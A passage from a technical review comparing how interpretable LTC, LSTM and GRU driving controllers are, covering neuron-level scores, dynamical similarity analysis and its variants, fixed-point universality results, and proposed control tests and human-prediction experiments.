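The LSTM appears in both driving comparisons, and how interpretable it seems depends on the definition. Farsang and Grosu report that its saliency maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image in summer and areas beside the road in winter, which makes it one of the less interpretable networks by saliency. In Wang and colleagues' driving results, it has the second-largest gap and the best modularity, but also the most contradictions between its neurons.

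Part of this difference may come from how the studies were designed. Wang and colleagues used larger images, scored eight neurons, and trained networks to control both speed and steering, while Farsang and Grosu used 19 neurons and trained networks to control only steering. The two measures also apply to different parts of the controller. The saliency maps cover the convolutional network and the gap covers the recurrent one, so an LSTM's neurons could be well separated even if the features they receive are poor.

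Both studies' neuron scores rank LTC neurons first, the LSTM second and the GRU third, using the gap in one study and correlation with the steering in the other. This is only weak evidence that the measures agree, because two random orderings of three items match one time in six, and the LTC neurons had sparse wiring in one study and dense wiring in the other. Scoring one set of trained networks by saliency, correlation and the gap would be a much better test and would require no new training.

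### Comparing dynamics instead of neurons

Since scores for single neurons depend on the choice of axes, some researchers compare how the whole hidden state moves. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced one such method, dynamical similarity analysis, in *Beyond Geometry*. It measures whether two networks have similar dynamics, not whether either is easy to understand. But if an LTC and an LSTM had the same dynamics, any difference in how readable their neurons are would have to come from the choice of axes.

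Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe the method as follows.

1. Record the hidden states of both networks over time.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones, which gives a longer list of numbers for every time step. In this larger space, a linear model can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
3. Reduce the lists to the most important dimensions, and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next step from the present one.
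4. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other's, and measure the remaining difference.

With $A_x$ and $A_y$ for the two matrices, the distance is

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\left\| A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\right\|_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

To see what this does, give the separate controller some memory, so that $a$ keeps 90% of its value at each step and $b$ keeps 50%. The mixed controller then has a matrix that looks quite different:

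$$A_{separate} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{mixed} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and reflecting them turns one controller into the other, so the distance between them is 0. A controller in which both variables keep 90% of their value would be at a distance of 0.4 from each of them, because no rotation can change how fast a memory fades.

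Behrad and colleagues tested their faster version on a network whose stable states form a ring, which could store a direction. The measure stayed the same when they deformed the ring without breaking it, but changed when they gradually turned the ring into a line. The user still has to choose how many dimensions to keep, and the faster version includes an automatic rule for this because keeping too many adds spurious patterns and keeping too few loses real ones.

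*Beyond DSA* (2026) objects to step 4 because the best rotation need not correspond to any change of coordinates in the original network. For example, suppose the enlarged description of a neuron contains both its activity $x$ and $x^2$. A rotation or reflection can swap the two, but no change of coordinates for the neuron's activity could turn $x$ into $x^2$ and $x^2$ back into $x$. The proposed replacement considers only alignments that could come from a change of coordinates in the original network, and it correctly matched equivalent systems in cases where the original method should fail.

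Inputs are a bigger problem for controllers. *InputDSA* points out that the original method does not account for them, so it may classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. This happens constantly in closed loop. The remedy is to fit a second matrix for the effect of the input:

$$h_{t+1} = A\,h_t + B\,s_t$$

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses InputDSA to compare networks in three reinforcement-learning environments. The input $s_t$ includes the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. The method gives one distance for the networks' internal dynamics and another for how inputs enter them. For lane keeping, researchers could also play the same recorded drive to both networks, though this would show how they respond to driving they did not control.

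### What stays the same across architectures

The largest comparison of recurrent architectures suggests that geometry and dynamics can lead to different conclusions. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (a basic recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU and a simpler gated network), two activation functions, three sizes and four weight-penalty strengths, with 30 random seeds per combination.

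In one task, a network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to remember the latest pulse on each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared geometry by finding linear transformations that made two networks' activity as similar as possible. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, so two LSTMs looked more alike than an LSTM and a GRU.

The researchers then looked for fixed points. A typical network had eight stable ones, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones that directed its activity from one memory to another. They drew each network's fixed points as a graph whose arrows gave the probability of moving from one point to the next. By this measure, the solutions were very similar across all the architectures.

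The agreement was less complete in a task that required adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another. The arrangement of fixed points clustered strongly by activation function but not by architecture. All the architectures used the same general strategy, but the basic recurrent network stored the running total in a single direction of its hidden state, while the LSTM, the GRU and the simpler gated network spread it over many.

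If the same holds for driving, an engineer who defines interpretability by fixed points might give nearly the same explanation for an LSTM and a GRU, while a score for single neurons could rank them far apart. But these tasks had no camera and no feedback from actions to inputs, and the study included no liquid networks. Comparing fixed points also required the networks to have the same number of them. This requirement excluded fewer than 10% of the networks in the three-channel memory task, but the number may vary much more among controllers that respond to a changing road.

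### Control tests

Simple controls, such as scoring networks with random weights, would make any of these comparisons more informative. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, by their geometric measure, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function could look more alike than trained networks with different activation functions. The measure responded more to the networks' design than to what they had learned.

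Farsang and Grosu's correlation needs to be compared with that of untrained networks because slowly changing signals often correlate by chance. If a kilometre of road contains the equivalent of ten independent bends, two unrelated smooth curves would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.25. A network with smoother activity could have a higher correlation even before training. Running untrained LTCs and LSTMs on a recorded drive would give a baseline for each architecture.

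An untrained network cannot drive, so a closed-loop test needs a network that is at least partly trained. Reservoir networks, which include echo state networks, keep their recurrent weights fixed and train only the output. If a reservoir network that could drive scored as high as a fully trained network, the score would be weak evidence of what the recurrent part had learned.

Another control is a network that copies its output, like the copying controller. Researchers can build one by adding a layer in which every neuron repeats the steering command. The network drives exactly as before, and the copies don't show how it computed the command. A measure that ranks this network first, as the correlation score would, measures redundancy.

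Randomly rotating the recorded hidden states before scoring them takes even less computation, because it requires no new network. For the separate controller, the gap falls from 1 to an average of about 0.64 over all rotations, and to 0 at 45 degrees. If a real network's score is no higher than the average for its rotated versions, its neurons are no better aligned with the chosen behaviours than arbitrary mixtures of those neurons. Running this control on both an LTC and an LSTM would directly test whether one architecture is more likely to align individual neurons with the behaviours.

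None of these controls shows whether people understand the controller. To test that, researchers could ask participants to predict its next action. One group would see only the road, a second would also get explanations from an LTC, and a third would get explanations from an LSTM that drives equally well. A fourth group should get explanations from the wrong moment of the drive, because any official-looking text might make people more careful. An explanation's score is the improvement in prediction accuracy over seeing the road alone. The test should include many frames in which the controller steers badly.

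Such an experiment would need about 1,800 independent answers for each kind of network to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 4.5 percentage points in Wang and colleagues' experiment with ten participants. Researchers should also record how long people take, because in Lage and colleagues' study the difficulty of an explanation affected time but had no clear effect on accuracy. Asking what the car would do if one part of the scene changed would make the test harder, as similar questions did for the rules about aliens.
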